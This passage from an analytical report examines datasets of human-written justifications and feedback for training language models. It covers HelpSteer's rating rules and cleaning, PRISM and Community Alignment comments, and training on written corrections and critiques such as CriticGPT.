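| Helpfulness | 39.2 | 16.5 | 17.2 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Correctness | 67.7 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 62.4 | 55.1 | 41.9 |
| Coherence | 66.5 | 49.5 | 50.0 | 56.5 | 54.0 | 39.1 |
| Complexity | 17.1 | 9.2 | 8.6 | 10.7 | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| Verbosity | 46.5 | 31.2 | 31.3 | 33.5 | 38.0 | 21.7 |
| Average length (characters) | 483 | 215 | 228 | 223 | 247 | 144 |
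| Qualities per justification | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

HelpSteer3's justifications are 55% shorter than HelpSteer2's and mention 34% fewer qualities. Raters also wrote less about each quality, about 140 characters instead of 200.

They did not cut every subject equally. The share of justifications with a helpfulness word fell by 58%, from 39.2% to 16.5%, while the share with a correctness word fell by 27%, from 67.7% to 49.4%. Some of this gap is arithmetic. A rater who refers to correctness three times in a long text will probably still do so once in a short one, so common subjects survive shortening better than rare ones. Suppose that HelpSteer3's justifications were simply random excerpts from texts like HelpSteer2's. If a share s of the long texts mentioned a quality, then the share of short texts mentioning it would be roughly

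1 − (1 − s)^(215/483).

This predicts 20% for helpfulness, 40% for correctness, 39% for coherence, 8% for complexity and 24% for verbosity. The actual rates for correctness, coherence and verbosity were well above the prediction, and the rate for helpfulness was below it. The formula is crude because it assumes keywords are spread evenly through the text. Still, the comparison suggests that raters with less room kept specific complaints and dropped general ones. That is a sensible way to shorten a justification, because calling a response "more helpful" adds little to calling it "better".

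Other changes could also have made the helpfulness words less common. "Instruction" is one of them, and following instructions was the first criterion in HelpSteer2's guidelines but part of correctness in HelpSteer3's. HelpSteer3's raters had also just written a separate explanation of each answer's helpfulness, so they may have seen no reason to repeat themselves.

The general part of HelpSteer3 is the fairest comparison with HelpSteer2, since both are in English, leave out programming and came through Scale AI. Its figures are almost the same as those for HelpSteer3 as a whole, so neither the new languages nor the programming questions caused the drop. But the questions and the answering models were different, and over 40% of the raters for the general part were outside the US. The word limit is the most likely cause of the shorter text, and Wang and colleagues give the same explanation,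 but isolating its effect would require controlled experiments on wording.

The multilingual part is a poor test of the limit, because its raters had the same 50-word limit as the others and used about half of it. Wang and colleagues attribute the low counts for every quality to the shortness of the justifications. The justifications may be short because the questions were easy or because Translated trained its raters differently. Having to write in English about an answer in Korean or Polish could also have discouraged raters from adding a second reason.

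### When the guidelines suggest the reason

Justifications mention verbosity more often for programming answers than for general ones (38.0% against 31.3%). Wang and colleagues think this is because NVIDIA had asked the programming raters to check whether the code contained enough explanatory comments. Complexity also comes up more often for programming answers (12.5% against 8.6%), which they attribute to raters having to consider coding style and readability.

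This seems plausible. The justifications in the code part are slightly longer and mention every quality more often, but mentions of complexity and verbosity rise by 45% and 21%, compared with 8% to 14% for the other qualities. The answers in that part were also longer, at about 2,100 characters compared with 1,700, which might have prompted remarks about length even without the guidelines. If the researchers are right, a developer who counts these reasons to learn what programmers care about will partly be measuring the effect of the guidelines.

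The keyword lists count some reasons twice, so the totals in the last row of the table overstate how many separate reasons raters gave. "Easier to understand" counts towards both complexity ("easier") and correctness ("understand"), although the rater probably meant clarity. "Missing details" counts towards both correctness and verbosity. The lists also have no words for replying in the wrong language, even though NVIDIA specifically told multilingual raters to penalise it.

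The percentages themselves are uncertain too. In the HelpSteer2-Preference paper, Wang and colleagues had applied the same lists to a random subset of the HelpSteer2 justifications and found far lower figures of 11.0% for helpfulness, 12.9% for correctness and 3.5% for coherence. Sampling can't explain a difference this large, so the two counts must have used different methods. Wang and colleagues also had a language model read the same subset, which gave 77.5% for helpfulness, 61.4% for correctness and 30.3% for coherence. Comparing columns within the 2025 table is safer than relying on any single percentage.

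The language model also checked for 24 other factors, several of them related to tone. It found politeness in 0.6% of the justifications, friendliness in 1.4% and empathy in 0.5%. Wang and colleagues take these low figures as a sign that their guidance to focus on substance had worked. But the counts would be the same if tone still affected raters' choices and they wrote down reasons that fit the guidelines instead.

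### What cleaning removes

For HelpSteer3, the researchers cleaned the choices in three steps:

1. They deleted any pair that even one rater had marked "Neither response is valid".
2. If a pair had more than three ratings, they kept the three that were closest together.
3. They deleted the pair if those three ratings still spanned more than two points.

The researchers then averaged the three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number. They kept pairs that rounded to zero in the public dataset but did not train reward models on them. In HelpSteer2, the limit on the span removed 10% of pairs, and another 22% rounded to zero.

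Although the papers do not state this, these rules ensure that in every pair used to train a reward model, all the remaining raters chose the same answer. Because the scale has no zero, two raters who choose different answers are at least two points apart. If they are more than two points apart, the third step deletes the pair. If they are exactly two points apart, every rating must be −1 or +1, and three such ratings with mixed signs average −1/3 or +1/3, which rounds to zero, so the pair is also excluded.

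Suppose several raters compare the sourdough answers, A and B, using negative numbers when they prefer A. One rater finds B condescending and gives −1, while the rest prefer B because it is more complete.

| Ratings | Result |
|---|---|
| −1, +1, +1 | Average rounds to zero, so the pair is left out of training |
| −1, +1, +2 | Span of three points, so the pair is deleted |
| −1, +1, +2, +2 | The −1 is dropped, and B goes into training as "better" |

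The objection disappears from training every time. In the last case, the reward model also learns to favour the condescending answer.

The first step deletes every pair that any rater marked as having no valid answer, along with all the raters' explanations of what went wrong. This removes some of the most serious objections, since raters were supposed to use this option only for egregious failures. HelpSteer2's guidelines give the example of a user who asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The two answers are 8 pm and 10 pm, but the correct one is 4 or 5 am the next day. A single rater who is unusually strict, or unusually well informed, can remove a pair that the others found acceptable, and adding raters makes this more likely. If each rater independently had a 5% chance of choosing the option, three raters would eliminate 14% of pairs and five would eliminate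 23%.

The results in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggest that the later steps mostly affect matters of taste. The researchers obtained HelpSteer2's individual scores, including those NVIDIA had removed, and inferred each rater's choice from the difference between the two helpfulness scores. In 24% of pairs, raters favoured different answers and at least one had a clear preference. The researchers examined a sample of these pairs by hand and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, sometimes several for one pair. Length was a likely cause in 44% of the sample, formatting in 32%, factual or other errors in 24%, an ambiguous request in 22%, taste in creative writing in 22% and complexity in 10%. These pairs are probably similar to the ones NVIDIA deleted, though not exactly the same.

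In HelpSteer2, helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.06 with verbosity scores and 0.94 with correctness scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity has little influence on the raters. The low correlation could also mean that some raters like long answers and others dislike them, so their preferences cancel out in the average. Zhang and colleagues' finding supports this second explanation. The cleaned data used to train a reward model would contain few of the pairs on which the two groups disagreed.

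Scale AI also removed ratings by people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Under the disagreement rule, a rater with unusual but stable tastes would be hard to tell from a careless one. In all, about half of the ratings collected for HelpSteer2 were left out of the dataset.

### The case for cleaning

NVIDIA had good reasons to remove so much. Its researchers read early feedback for HelpSteer3 and found that lone dissenters were usually mistaken. About a quarter of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined involved errors, which some raters may have missed.

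Cleaning raised agreement on HelpSteer2's choices from a weighted kappa of 0.489 to 0.843, and to 0.878 without ties. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The increase is weak evidence of better data, because deleting disagreements raises agreement whether or not the deleted ratings were wrong.

The accuracy of the trained reward models is stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues tested theirs on RewardBench, a set of nearly 3,000 pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and found that discarding data gave a modest but useful gain. The model trained on cleaned data scored 93.7%. Accuracy fell to 92.7% when the researchers put the pairs with a wide span back into the training data, and to 92.3% when they also used every rating instead of the closest three.

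But RewardBench accepts only one winner per pair, so it can't measure what a developer loses by ignoring people who disagree. Zhang and colleagues tested their models against the choices of all the HelpSteer2 raters, including dissenters. An ordinary reward model scored 68.3% after training on aggregated choices and 67.8% after training on everyone's. Neither version could predict which pairs would divide people. A model that predicted a range of scores for each answer was just as accurate, at 68.4%, and did slightly better than chance at identifying divisive pairs. So keeping the disagreements need not reduce accuracy if the reward model can represent them. These models had 8 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for NVIDIA's, and might not benefit from cleaning in the same way.

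### Training on scores, choices and reasons

HelpSteer2 has scores, choices and justifications for the same answers, which let Wang and colleagues compare all three as training data. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model on each.

| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scores for all five qualities | 92.4% |
| Helpfulness scores only | 93.0% |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5% |
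| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted choices | 93.7% |
| Full justifications | 88.1% |
| Only the sentence stating the preference | 88.4% |
| Only the label, written out as text | 90.0% |

Scores and choices were about equally useful, and the best model used both. Pushing the model's weights further in the direction that training had already moved them raised the top score to 94.1%. The four extra qualities did not improve accuracy, perhaps because correctness scores nearly duplicate helpfulness scores and the other three are only weakly related to helpfulness.

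Using the strength of each preference did help, though early Anthropic work had discarded it. Wang and colleagues multiplied the Bradley-Terry loss by 1 for "slightly better" pairs, 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". They expect this to make training more robust, because raters make more mistakes when the difference is small. It also means that a mild objection counts a third as much as a serious one, if cleaning doesn't remove it altogether.

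The last three rows of the table come from a different kind of model, which takes both answers as input and generates its verdict as text. Training it on the full justifications gave worse results than training it on the label alone. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model can work out why one answer is better more effectively on its own than by imitating people's explanations.

The overall figure combines mixed results. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, where both answers are fairly good, the model trained on full justifications scored 82.2%, against 80.0% for labels alone. These questions are the closest to what HelpSteer2's raters were judging. On maths and programming, it scored 84.9% against 90.9%, and HelpSteer2 contains hardly any programming. Written reasons may help with the kinds of questions they discuss and reduce accuracy elsewhere. Using up to three raters' justifications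 per pair instead of one raised accuracy on the difficult chat questions from 71.7% to 82.2%. The researchers caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks with free-form text, and that a larger or more structured dataset could give a different answer.

### Longer explanations of each answer

In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), raters also had to explain each helpfulness score in 2 to 10 sentences, or 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other answer. Each explanation had to begin with "The response is", followed by "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" and the word "helpful". The released dataset has up to three explanations for each of 81,642 answers.

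These explanations average 438 characters, or a little over 70 words at about six characters per word, which is much closer to the 50-word minimum than to the maximum. The multilingual ones average 339 characters, or fewer than 60 words. Those for code are the longest, at 519 characters, which the researchers attribute to raters having more concrete faults to report. Despite the minimum, the explanations are shorter on average than HelpSteer2's justifications, which had no length rule.

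NVIDIA sent many of the answers to other workers, who revised them using the explanations. It left out answers that most raters had called perfectly helpful, which needed no changes, and those most had called not helpful, which needed complete rewriting. The worst answers therefore have explanations but no corrections. At first, many workers ignored the explanations and changed whatever they disliked. Those revisions shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, whereas revisions that followed the explanations lengthened them by 33. The researchers suspect that deleting text was easier than writing it.

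They then trained one model to write such explanations and another to revise answers in response. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests graded by an AI judge, the original answers scored 85.0. Revised answers scored 86.4 when the second model had explanations and 84.5 when it was trained to revise without them. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. On AlpacaEval, which has easier requests, revised answers scored 64.4 with explanations and 67.4 without. Written feedback seems to help mainly when an answer's flaws are hard to see. Researchers have also trained judge models on these explanations.

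In *RLBFF*, Wang and colleagues used the written explanations without training a model to imitate them. They had a language model turn each explanation into yes-or-no judgments, such as "includes inline comments: no", and then trained a reward model to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle. Models trained this way outperformed Bradley-Terry models trained on the same questions and answers. This suggests that HelpSteer2's justifications gave disappointing results more because of how the researchers used them than because the text lacked information.

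The conversion discarded most of what raters had written. The compulsory opening produced many useless "helpfulness" judgments, which made up 4.5% of the total, so the researchers removed them. They also removed the 13.8% in which an answer only partly satisfied a principle. The strictest filter kept a principle only if every other rater of the same answer had raised a very similar one. About 100,000 of the 1.2 million principles remained after all the filters, an average of 1.27 per explanation. That average must exclude explanations that kept no principles, which implies that about two-thirds of explanations kept none.

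Wang and colleagues knew that this would discard correct principles, and accepted it to avoid training on mistaken ones. But when only one rater raises a point, the others may still agree with it, as the translation and inference studies found. If three raters would all endorse an objection, and each has a 50% chance of writing it down, all three will write it down only one time in eight.

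## Explanations from the general public: PRISM and Community Alignment

HelpSteer's raters applied NVIDIA's criteria in a fixed order. PRISM and Community Alignment recruited broader samples of people and told them to judge by their own preferences. PRISM's participants commented once per conversation, at the end. Community Alignment's raters explained individual choices, but fewer than half of the choices they made.

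### PRISM: one comment per conversation

In late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). They recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. They asked each person to hold six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. They gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer.

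Up to four models, drawn from 21, replied to the opening message. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which offered two replies at every later turn. Afterwards, participants used more sliders to rate possible reasons for their first choice, such as how well written the reply was. Finally, they filled in a text box with these instructions:

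| Wording | What a participant might write |
|---|---|
| "Give the model some feedback on the conversation as whole." | An overall verdict |
| "Hypothetically, what would an ideal interaction for you look like here?" | A description of a reply that no model gave |
| "What was good and what was bad?" | Merits and faults |
| "What (if anything) was missing?" | Omissions |
| "What would you change to make the conversation better?" | Language feedback |

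This is the wording in the paper's appendix. The main text has a slightly different version, which doesn't mention the model.

All 8,011 conversations have a comment, averaging 29 words. That is about as long as a HelpSteer3 justification without its compulsory opening, but each comment has to cover a whole conversation, in which the participant rejected about five replies on average.

PRISM is therefore a poor record of why participants reject answers. Suppose the condescending sourdough answer is one of the four opening replies. The participant rates it low, then talks to a different model for another two or three turns. By the time the text box appears, the condescending answer is several minutes old, and the instructions cover the whole conversation.

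The broad questions do bring out faults that no scale covers. After a conversation about what to cook for dinner, one participant wanted the model to mention other food traditions and wrote, "Not everything is US based." Other comments were about the study itself. The researchers had capped the length of model replies, and some participants complained that the replies ended abruptly.

In Kirk and colleagues' list of the 20 most common adjectives in the comments, "helpful" (437 uses) and "informative" (433) come first, but "human" (173), "personal" (145) and "neutral" (129) also appear. A count like this can combine opposite opinions. In a survey before the conversations, 332 participants (22%) used an "Other" box to add qualities they considered important in a chatbot. Some wanted one that "is human-like", and others one that "doesn't pretend to be human". Many of the entries overlapped with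 qualities already on the list.

The survey also asked people to describe how an AI should behave. One participant's published fragment includes the word "patronising", so they had apparently thought of the sourdough objection before seeing any answers. The importance people gave a quality in the survey correlated only weakly with how much they later said it had influenced their choices. The sliders about those choices are hard to interpret, because participants who rated a reply highly on a quality also tended to say they had chosen it for that quality, with safety as the main exception. They may have been expressing general approval rather than identifying a reason.

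### Community Alignment: who had to explain

Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raters were hired through a data vendor, which paid them $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education. At each turn, a rater picked the best of four answers. The first questions were prewritten, and raters wrote the later ones themselves. The instructions told raters to rely "solely on your own opinion" and to ignore what "the company or others might value".

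The published instructions do not include the exact question about reasons. The paper says that it asked for an open-ended justification, so a rater who preferred Response B, for example, had to explain why in detail. One rater chose an answer for its "measured advice" and for recognising that children develop at different speeds. An explanation like this shows why the rater preferred one answer, but not what was wrong with the other three.

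| | Training | Main collection |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations required | At every turn of ten conversations | For 28% of annotations |
| Attention tests | 9.4% of tasks | None described |
| Audit of explanations | Auditors rated them high, medium or low in quality | Similar audit |
| Consequence of poor explanations | A group of 500 raters could not move on until 85% of its explanations were medium or high | Removal after two or more poor explanations, or for copying or suspected use of AI |

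In the full dataset, 44% of comparisons have an explanation. Most of the rest lack one because annotators weren't asked for it. Zhang and colleagues describe the main-phase explanations as a quality check, which doesn't require one for every choice. They do not say how they selected the 28% of main-phase comparisons that have explanations, or how that figure fits with the overall 44%. The two figures would be consistent if about 22% of the released comparisons came from the training phase, where every choice needed a reason (22% + 0.28 × 78% ≈ 44%).

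If raters had no say in which choices they explained, these gaps are less of a problem than those left by an optional text box, but some objections still go unrecorded. At least ten people judged the same set of answers for each of 2,582 prompts. If one person in ten holds an objection, a group of ten has a 65% chance of including someone who holds it. If raters have to explain a random 44% of their choices, the chance that at least one person with the objection has to give a reason falls to 36%.

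In each attention test, only one answer was relevant. For example, a request for a school science essay might come with an essay, a recipe, a joke and an answer about booking a Mediterranean cruise. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more tests during training. But ten tasks would include about one test on average. If the tests came up at random, only a quarter of raters would have seen two or more, so this rule could not have caught most careless raters. Groups also had to pass 85% of their tests before moving on.

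These tests identify people who aren't reading and the audits identify weak writing, but neither shows whether an explanation is sincere. A fluent but made-up explanation could pass an audit that a sincere one, such as "B talks down to me", would fail for lack of detail. Over the whole project, the researchers removed more than 350 raters for failing several checks.

Raters also had to write their explanations in English so that the vendor could audit them, even when the conversation was in Hindi or Italian. A French rater who was annoyed that an answer used the familiar "tu" would have had to explain this in English, and might have given a simpler reason instead.

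The requirements made the raters less typical of the general public. In each country, 74% to 82% of raters had completed post-secondary education. In India, 69% were men, and raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 raters balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but could not balance it by education. PRISM's sample also skews White, Western and educated, and everyone in it spoke English.

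### How the answers on offer limit the reasons

If all four answers express the same values, a rater's choice among them can't show which values that person prefers.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens, using two scales based on the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression. They had models answer each everyday question four times and used GPT-4o to classify the answers. They then asked for all four answers at once, with an instruction to produce "responses that represent diverse values".

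The table shows how often a set of four included at least one traditional or survival-oriented answer. If each separate answer has the same chance p of being traditional, a set of four includes one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^4. The last two rows use this formula to estimate p and the number of separate answers needed to match the sets generated together.

| | Traditional | Survival-oriented |
|---|---|---|
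| Four separate answers | 15% | 30% |
| Four answers generated together | 60% | 53% |
| Implied chance per separate answer | 4% | 9% |
| Separate answers needed to match | 23 | 9 |

The actual number needed is probably higher, because some questions rarely produce a traditional answer. The percentages are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with human labels on only 80% to 91% of test answers. Even with joint generation, about half of the sets had no survival-oriented answer.

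In one example, a user wrote, "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" In four separate attempts, GPT-4o began every answer with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four answers together, one suggested spending five minutes on the task and warned that chatting might be another way to delay. Another said that life isn't all about productivity.

A rater who hates being lectured by chatbots will choose among the four friendly answers by length or phrasing and give that as the reason. The rater won't mention disliking lectures, because none of the answers is one. If one answer warned about delaying, the same rater would probably reject it and explain why.

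A rater with the opposite taste could complain that none of the friendly answers encouraged the user to get back to work. To do so, the rater would have to imagine an answer that isn't on the screen, which PRISM encouraged by asking participants what was missing. Zhang and colleagues quote a PRISM participant who wanted the model to ask questions because "a conversation is a back and forth". However, PRISM's participants compared answers that models had produced separately. Community Alignment's raters saw more varied answers but only had to explain their choice. A project could easily combine varied answers with a question about what was missing.

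A model learns little from even a perfectly consistent rater if the answers being compared are too similar. Zhang and colleagues took PRISM's questions, had an AI judge always choose the most traditional answer, and used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on those choices. With PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the trained model's answers were more traditional than the untrained model's 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. With answers that a single model had generated together, the figure was 81%. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so the experiment measures how much the model could learn from the answers, not whether people would like the outcome.

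It is less clear how badly ordinary answers serve people. In a separate survey, 15,000 people from nationally representative samples chose among three answers written to differ in values and one ordinary answer from Llama. By the study's measure, the values in 21 models' English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences, but this figure excludes every case in which someone picked the ordinary answer. People picked it 61% of the time in the United States and 35% of the time in India, compared with 25% expected by chance. Many people seem content with the default, perhaps for reasons unrelated to values.

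Varied answers also influence what raters write about, as NVIDIA's guidelines seem to have. When four answers differ mainly in values, raters will mostly cite values to explain their choices and may pay less attention to accuracy or length.

### Different reasons for the same label

People who agree on a label may have different reasons for it. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) studied this with 744 raters in six groups, defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). The raters judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered common-sense questions, and highlighted the words that supported their answer. One person from each group labelled each item.

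All six raters chose the same label for 522 of the 1,243 items. On these items, the words White raters marked had the highest average overlap with other groups' marks, and young Black raters' marks had the lowest, especially for the reviews. One common-sense question asks where people would stand in a line outside, and the expected answer is a bus depot. Jakobsen and colleagues point out that one person might base that answer on "people standing" and another on "a line outside".

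The study gives better evidence that reasons vary than that demographic groups cause the variation. Each group supplied only one rater per item, so the study could not test whether two young Black raters, for example, would have agreed with each other more than with anyone else. The researchers also replaced many people whose stated ethnicity differed from their recruitment profile, often Latino raters who identified as White, which made the groups more distinct than they really are. People's reasons probably differ more when they choose between chatbot replies, where taste matters more, than they did on these tasks, which have fairly clear answers.

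PRISM shows differences between individuals more directly. Nearly everyone said that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. Opinions on whether a chatbot should reflect the user's own values varied widely around an average of 54. Some participants happened to ask almost identical questions. For instance, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people disagreed about which replies were better even when the question and the replies were the same.

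Developers who want to keep such differences, as Plank recommends in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022), need to know which ones are stable. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* models a rater's judgment as an interpretation that most people share plus a lasting personal difference. It separates both from how reliably the rater expresses the judgment. Estimating the personal part takes many judgments from the same person. Community Alignment is better suited to this than PRISM because it has a median of 67 comparisons per rater, against PRISM's 19, and many people judged the same answers.

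### Which objections the public and specialists notice

The comments suggest what each kind of rater is likely to notice, but a direct comparison with HelpSteer's raters isn't possible because the questions, answers and instructions were all different.

Specialists have an advantage in spotting faults that take knowledge to recognise. PRISM's participants often praised replies for being factual, and one liked that a reply included "dates and factual information". That explains the preference, but it does not show that anyone checked the dates. A developer who needs accurate critiques of medical advice or code should not expect them from a representative sample.

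Lay raters are more useful for learning how people react to an answer. PRISM's participants gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions." Specialists who read hundreds of answers may stop noticing such phrases, or not mention them because the guidelines focus on correctness. However, refusals and disclaimers, together with length and formatting, explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

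The sourdough example shows how the two can conflict. A professional baker might reject A because it never mentions throwing half the starter away, while a beginner might reject B as condescending. Both objections are reasonable, but they lead to opposite labels.

Recruiting a broad sample doesn't guarantee that minority objections count. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups pick one chatbot for everyone. In the American sample, the models picked by 100 randomly chosen White participants suited the whole population slightly better than those picked by 100 representative participants, but suited non-White people worse. No model was the favourite in more than 45% of cases. If a developer averages everyone's judgments into one score, the majority's preferences will usually prevail, even if the project took care to recruit and question everyone else.

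## Written corrections and critiques that models are trained on

The comments in PRISM and Community Alignment are mainly useful as evidence about people. Other projects train models on what raters write, so the text has to suit the training method. "B talks down to me" is a good rationale, but "Cut the remarks about beginners and forgetting" is easier for a model to act on.

| Use of the text | What the rater has to write | What the model trains on |
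|---|---|---|
| Revising answers | A fault, described so that a model can fix it | The revised answer |
| Teaching a model to criticise | Specific faults, or explanations of faults planted on purpose | The critiques, or ratings of a model's critiques |
| Adding reasons to preference labels | Why one answer beat the other, though a machine can supply this | The reason and the choice |
| Learning from users' replies | Nothing on request | Whatever the user complains about |

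### Turning a correction into a better answer

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, used written feedback to teach GPT-3 to summarise Reddit posts. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model summarises a post.
2. A rater writes down what is wrong with the summary.
3. The model drafts five revisions, using the post, the summary and the feedback.
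4. The model judges whether each revision takes the feedback into account. The researchers put this question in five different wordings and keep the revision with the highest average value of P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).
5. The researchers train GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post alone, by minimising −log P(revision | post).

The feedback drops out at the last step, so the finished model doesn't need any from its users.

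The 31 raters came from Surge AI, a data vendor. For each post, a rater compared two summaries, wrote feedback on a third, and wrote an ideal summary of their own. Raters were instructed to give feedback on "the single, most important shortcoming", as briefly as possible. Of this feedback, 77% was about missing information, 16% about accuracy, 5% about coherence and 2% about anything else. In 92% of cases, raters said they had no other important shortcoming to report. One objection may well be enough for a summary of a sentence or two, but not for the longer answers in CH-Wang's study, where raters usually disliked several passages.

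Writing the feedback took about three minutes, three times as long as comparing two summaries and only 13 seconds less than writing an ideal summary from scratch. For texts this short, criticising saved little time over writing, although people often justify language feedback on the grounds that criticising is easier than doing.

To find out whether the feedback improved the revisions, Scheurer and colleagues also asked the model to revise its summaries without any.

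| Summary | Preferred to the original | Fixed the rater's main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Revised without feedback | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Revised with feedback | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Best of five revisions with feedback | 69.1% | 57.4% |
| Written by a person | 83.2% | 74.0% |

The feedback clearly directed the model to the fault the rater had in mind. It improved overall quality less, since the model could already improve a summary by trying again without feedback. Even the selected revisions missed the rater's main complaint 43% of the time, and those revisions were still used for training.

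The researchers then trained GPT-3 on 5,000 of these revisions and asked people to compare its summaries with human ones. People preferred the model's summaries 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% for a model trained on human-written summaries and 27.3% for one trained on unrevised drafts, with standard errors of 1.7 points. In a second evaluation, the models trained on revisions and on human-written summaries scored almost the same, at 36.0% and 35.4%. The revisions worked as well as the human summaries for training, even though the human summaries were better written. The researchers suggest that GPT-3 could more easily imitate text that resembled its own.

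The plain comparisons did better than either. When a reward model trained on them picked the best of 64 summaries, people preferred its choice to a human summary 45.1% of the time. Combining this selection with training on revisions raised the figure to 50.8%, so the feedback and the labels seem to carry different information. Comparisons also took raters a third as long, although generating 64 summaries for every answer takes more computation.

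These results are now mostly of historical interest. In a test where the model only had to delete named offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, and a version with 6.7 billion parameters succeeded 8.2% of the time. By 2025, CH-Wang and colleagues were getting usable revisions from a model with 8 billion parameters. The GPT-3 experiment had no condition in which the model trained on revisions made without feedback, so it is unclear how much of the final gain came from the raters' feedback.

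A 2022 version of the experiment suggests that the wording of the request for feedback matters. People were instructed to say how the summary should improve, whereas under the 2023 guidelines they could describe a fault in any way they liked. Feedback raised the revisions' win rate by about 10 points in 2022 and by 4.5 points in 2023. But the researchers wrote the 2022 feedback themselves, and they list several other differences between the two studies, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

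### Which corrections survive

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to short Python programs. Raters picked one of a model's failed attempts at a task, explained what was wrong and how to fix it, and made the smallest edit that would pass the tests. Each example took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

Revisions of code are easy to select because a program can test them. The researchers trained a revising model on 44 of the raters' examples. They then gave it feedback on 128 other programs, and it produced at least one working revision for 78 of them. They trained the final model on the working revisions of those 78 programs.

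| Training data | Test problems solved on the first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Reference solutions supplied with the problems | 22% |
| Feedback and revisions both written by InstructGPT | 19% or 25%, depending on the prompt |
| Raters' own corrected programs | 33% |
| Revisions based on raters' feedback | 36% |

The three-point difference between the last two rows means little with only 100 test problems. The gap between human and machine feedback is larger, but InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote both the feedback and the revisions in the machine-feedback condition, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the feedback. Chen and colleagues expected the gap to shrink as models improved.

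The feedback on the other 50 programs had no effect on the final model. These programs were probably not a random sample, because the revising model succeeded less often when the feedback covered more bugs. The raters had also been told to choose attempts that looked easy to correct. Both filters favour programs with one small fault over programs that are wrong throughout, so a developer who studied only the surviving feedback would underestimate how serious the model's mistakes are.

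Chen and colleagues propose splitting long feedback into steps, and CH-Wang and colleagues later did something similar with marked passages. Splitting feedback would be better than asking raters for a single fault, because the dataset would keep every objection even if the model addressed them one at a time.

Stronger models may need less explanation. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used machine-written critiques that quoted the faulty passage, explained the error and suggested a fix. Small Llama models generally corrected factual errors better with these critiques than with a general instruction to improve the text. For GPT-4, the general instruction worked about as well by most measures on one of the two test sets, as long as a separate program had first found that the summary contained an error.

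### Teaching models to write critiques

OpenAI collected critiques to train models that help raters find faults. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), contractors read summaries of one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and wrote a series of critiques, starting with the most serious. Each critique was supposed to cover one issue and be more specific than "This answer could be better". The contractors also graded the severity of each fault and had to write at least one critique of any summary they gave less than full marks. OpenAI trained the model to imitate these critiques directly.

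Raters then reviewed new summaries and were told to write as many critiques as they could. Some also saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could accept with a click and then edit. The raters who saw these suggestions submitted about 50% more critiques than raters working alone. On summaries written by a model, the share with at least one critique rose from 54% to 78%, and the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. In an earlier trial, showing eight suggestions did not increase the average time per summary, which stayed at a little over six minutes.

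*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) deals with critiques of code rather than summaries. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into a program written by ChatGPT and described it as if they had caught it in a code review. They were asked to check that an existing critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered program, already knowing the bug that a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a reward model on those ratings and used it to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques.

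Because the rater planted the fault, the rater's text serves here as an answer key. It needs to be an accurate critique and does not record the rater's preferences. The answer key was important because raters agreed less about critiques of unaltered code, and critics trained only on such code performed much worse.

People preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring bugs and over 80% of the time on planted bugs. The human reviewers spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poorer results mainly to writing fewer comments, then to unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. Even with about 50 minutes per program, the reviewers did not list every problem, so a project that treats a rater's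 written list as complete risks missing some.

### Invented and trivial faults

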